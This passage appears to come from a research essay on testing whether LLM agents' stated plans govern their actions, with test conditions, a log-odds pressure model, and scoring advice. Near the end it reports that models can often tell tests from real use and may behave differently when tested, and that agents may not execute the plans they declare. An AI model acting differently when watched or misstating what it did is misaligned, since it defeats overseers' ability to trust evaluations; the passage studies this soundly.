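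She then tests each role in a pair of conditions:

| What the plan should do | Test condition | Comparison |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Survive irrelevant pressure | A colleague remarks that running tests is boring | The agent learns that the tests would erase the user's data |
| Prompt a search for means | The plan includes a comparison with last month's data, but not where to find them | The same files are there, but the plan leaves out the comparison |
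| Exclude conflicting options | A quick repair would rename a function that the plan leaves unchanged | An equally quick repair would leave the function's name alone |
| End when achieved or impossible | Someone else has fixed the bug, or the only copy of a necessary file has gone | The agent's first attempt fails, but the bug can still be fixed |

#### Pressure

An agent that ignores a colleague's irrelevant remark may be ignoring everything, so the researcher also has to check how it responds to news that matters. As in Jia's score, the researcher can take the share of runs in which the agent responds to the danger and subtract the share in which it gives in to the remark. If the agent cancels the tests in 90 of 100 runs when they would erase data, and in 5 of 100 after the remark, it scores 0.85.

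By increasing the pressure gradually, she can also look for the difference between control and influence. This resembles the proposed experiment on gym members, except that she can return the agent to exactly the same starting point each time. She measures the chance *p* that it runs the tests in terms of log-odds, the natural logarithm of *p* / (1 − *p*). If the plan is just one consideration added to the others, we might expect:

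```
log-odds of running the tests  =  a + b × (plan present) − c × (pressure)
```

Here *plan present* is 1 if the plan contains the line and 0 if it doesn't. The model assumes that the line always adds the same amount, *b*. Suppose that without pressure the agent runs the tests 90 per cent of the time with the line and 20 per cent without it, so that *b* is about 3.6. If the researcher then adds enough pressure, such as a tight deadline, to reduce the rate without the line to 5 per cent, the equation predicts that the agent with the line will run the tests about 65 per cent of the time.

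If the plan stops the agent from reconsidering, the figure should stay near 90 per cent. Once the pressure is strong enough to make the agent reconsider, the figure should fall to about 5 per cent, because the plan no longer has any influence. A result near 65 per cent would support the view that the plan is one more influence. The contrast will be less clear if the agent reconsiders in only some runs, so the researcher needs to test many levels of pressure. Considerations may also combine in a way other than simple addition.

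#### Means and conflicting options

Bratman allows people to leave details of a plan open until they need them, so the agent can wait to look for last month's data. The researcher should count a failure only if the agent reaches the comparison, or submits its work, without having looked. She needs the other condition because some agents search every folder whatever their plan says.

For conflicting options, the evidence is the difference in how often the agent accepts each repair. If it turns down both, it may reject quick repairs in general. If it accepts both, the plan isn't filtering its options. She should also check that the agent accepts the two repairs about equally often when its plan doesn't mention the function, because the agent might have some other reason to avoid renaming the function.

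#### Stopping

Existing evidence suggests that many agents would fail the last test. Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, gave four models 50 tasks described in ordinary language, ten of which had no solution. A hidden formal description of each task let a program check every action and determine whether the goal was possible. Over 1,800 runs, the models recognised fewer than 10 per cent of the impossible tasks they attempted, and they hardly ever gave up on a task that had a solution.

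These agents may have kept pursuing goals despite having enough information to drop them, or they may never have noticed that the goals were impossible. The agents that worked step by step made changes much more often than they checked the current state of the task. To separate the two explanations, a researcher can tell the agent outright that the file is permanently gone and see whether it stops trying to use it.

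#### Scoring, and what the results can't settle

Researchers should score the agent's tool calls wherever possible, because both people and models are bad at judging from its messages whether it followed a procedure. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) uses a verifier to check whether an agent's execution keeps the structure of its declared plan. But some questions, such as whether an edit counts as a repair, may need a judge. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues note that language-model judges tend to be lenient and sensitive to the question's framing. People should therefore check a sample of the judgements without knowing which version of the plan the agent had.

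Editing a plan may itself change how the agent behaves. Anthropic's experiment with "bread" showed that a model can sometimes recognise a reply as one it didn't mean to give, so an agent might treat an altered plan as someone else's. Replacement lines from the same agent's plans in other runs would be more natural, though they may not fit the task. Researchers who don't work for a commercial model's developer may be unable to edit its reasoning trace. They can still ask the agent to save its plan in a file and then edit the file themselves, but this tests the influence of the file, not the trace.

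An agent may also behave differently because it is being tested. In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues found that leading models could often tell tests from ordinary use, though not as well as people could. The researcher can reduce this problem by using copies of real tasks and comparing the results with logs from ordinary work. If the agent ran the tests in 90 per cent of her unedited runs but in only 60 per cent of similar jobs for real users, she can't assume that its plans have the same effect in ordinary use.
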